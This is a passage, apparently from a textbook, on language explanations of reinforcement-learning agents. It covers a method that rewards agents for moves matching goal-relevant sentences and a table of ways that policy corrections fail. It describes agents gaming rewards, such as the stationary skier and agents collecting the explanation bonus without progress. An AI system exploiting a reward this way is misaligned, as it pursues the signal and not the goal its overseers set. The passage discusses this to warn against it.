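where y is 0 if the sentence fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. A distance of 0.3 therefore gives an error of 0.09 for a sentence that fits and 0.49 for one that doesn't, so training pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart.

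While the agent learns to play, the model looks up the nearest sentence for each move. If the sentence names a concept that matters for the goal, the agent gets an extra reward. After training, the same model explains the agent's moves to people. It leaves out concepts that aren't important at the time and groups repeated steps, as in an explanation that the craft will alternate its left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce its tilt.

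Das and colleagues report that the agents learned about as fast as agents with expert-designed rewards, and that people performed significantly better at the tasks after reading the explanations. The method is a sensible way to get more out of labelled examples, but these results don't show that the explanations help anyone find faults. The model generates each explanation from the situation before and after a move, without using the policy's computation, so two policies that made the same move through different computations would get the same explanation.

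A wrong explanation does more harm with this method. Besides misleading the reader, who may notice the mistake, it changes the reward, so the agent learns to do whatever produces that explanation. The skier that stopped between the flags shows what can happen when a reward captures only part of the goal. A builder who uses this method should check the explanations before training starts, and watch the agent for moves that collect the extra reward without getting closer to the goal.

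### How the procedure goes wrong

| What goes wrong | Sign |
|---|---|
| The summary describes the policy as it was before training | The car switches from accelerating to braking at a different speed from the one in the text |
| The teacher accepts a bad action because its explanation sounds sensible | She rejects the same action when she sees it without the explanation |
| She changes the wrong part of the policy | The fault is still there, or the car changes only where it was already driving well |
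| Her laps contradict her instruction | The trained number keeps returning to her own driving speed, however she words the instruction |
| The policy can't represent what she asked for | The summary mentions her request, but no variable or operation in the policy carries it out |
| The explanation leaves out a constant | Every reason points one way and the action goes the other |
| The correction removes information the policy needs | Performance drops in ordinary conditions, as in Boxing |
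| The correction rewards a step towards the goal and not the goal itself | The extra reward rises while the result of the task stays the same, as with the stationary skier |
| The training track hides the fault | The car drives well from a normal start and badly from unusual starts or on new tracks |
| A later instruction overwrites an earlier correction | A situation that the car handled correctly after the correction goes wrong again |
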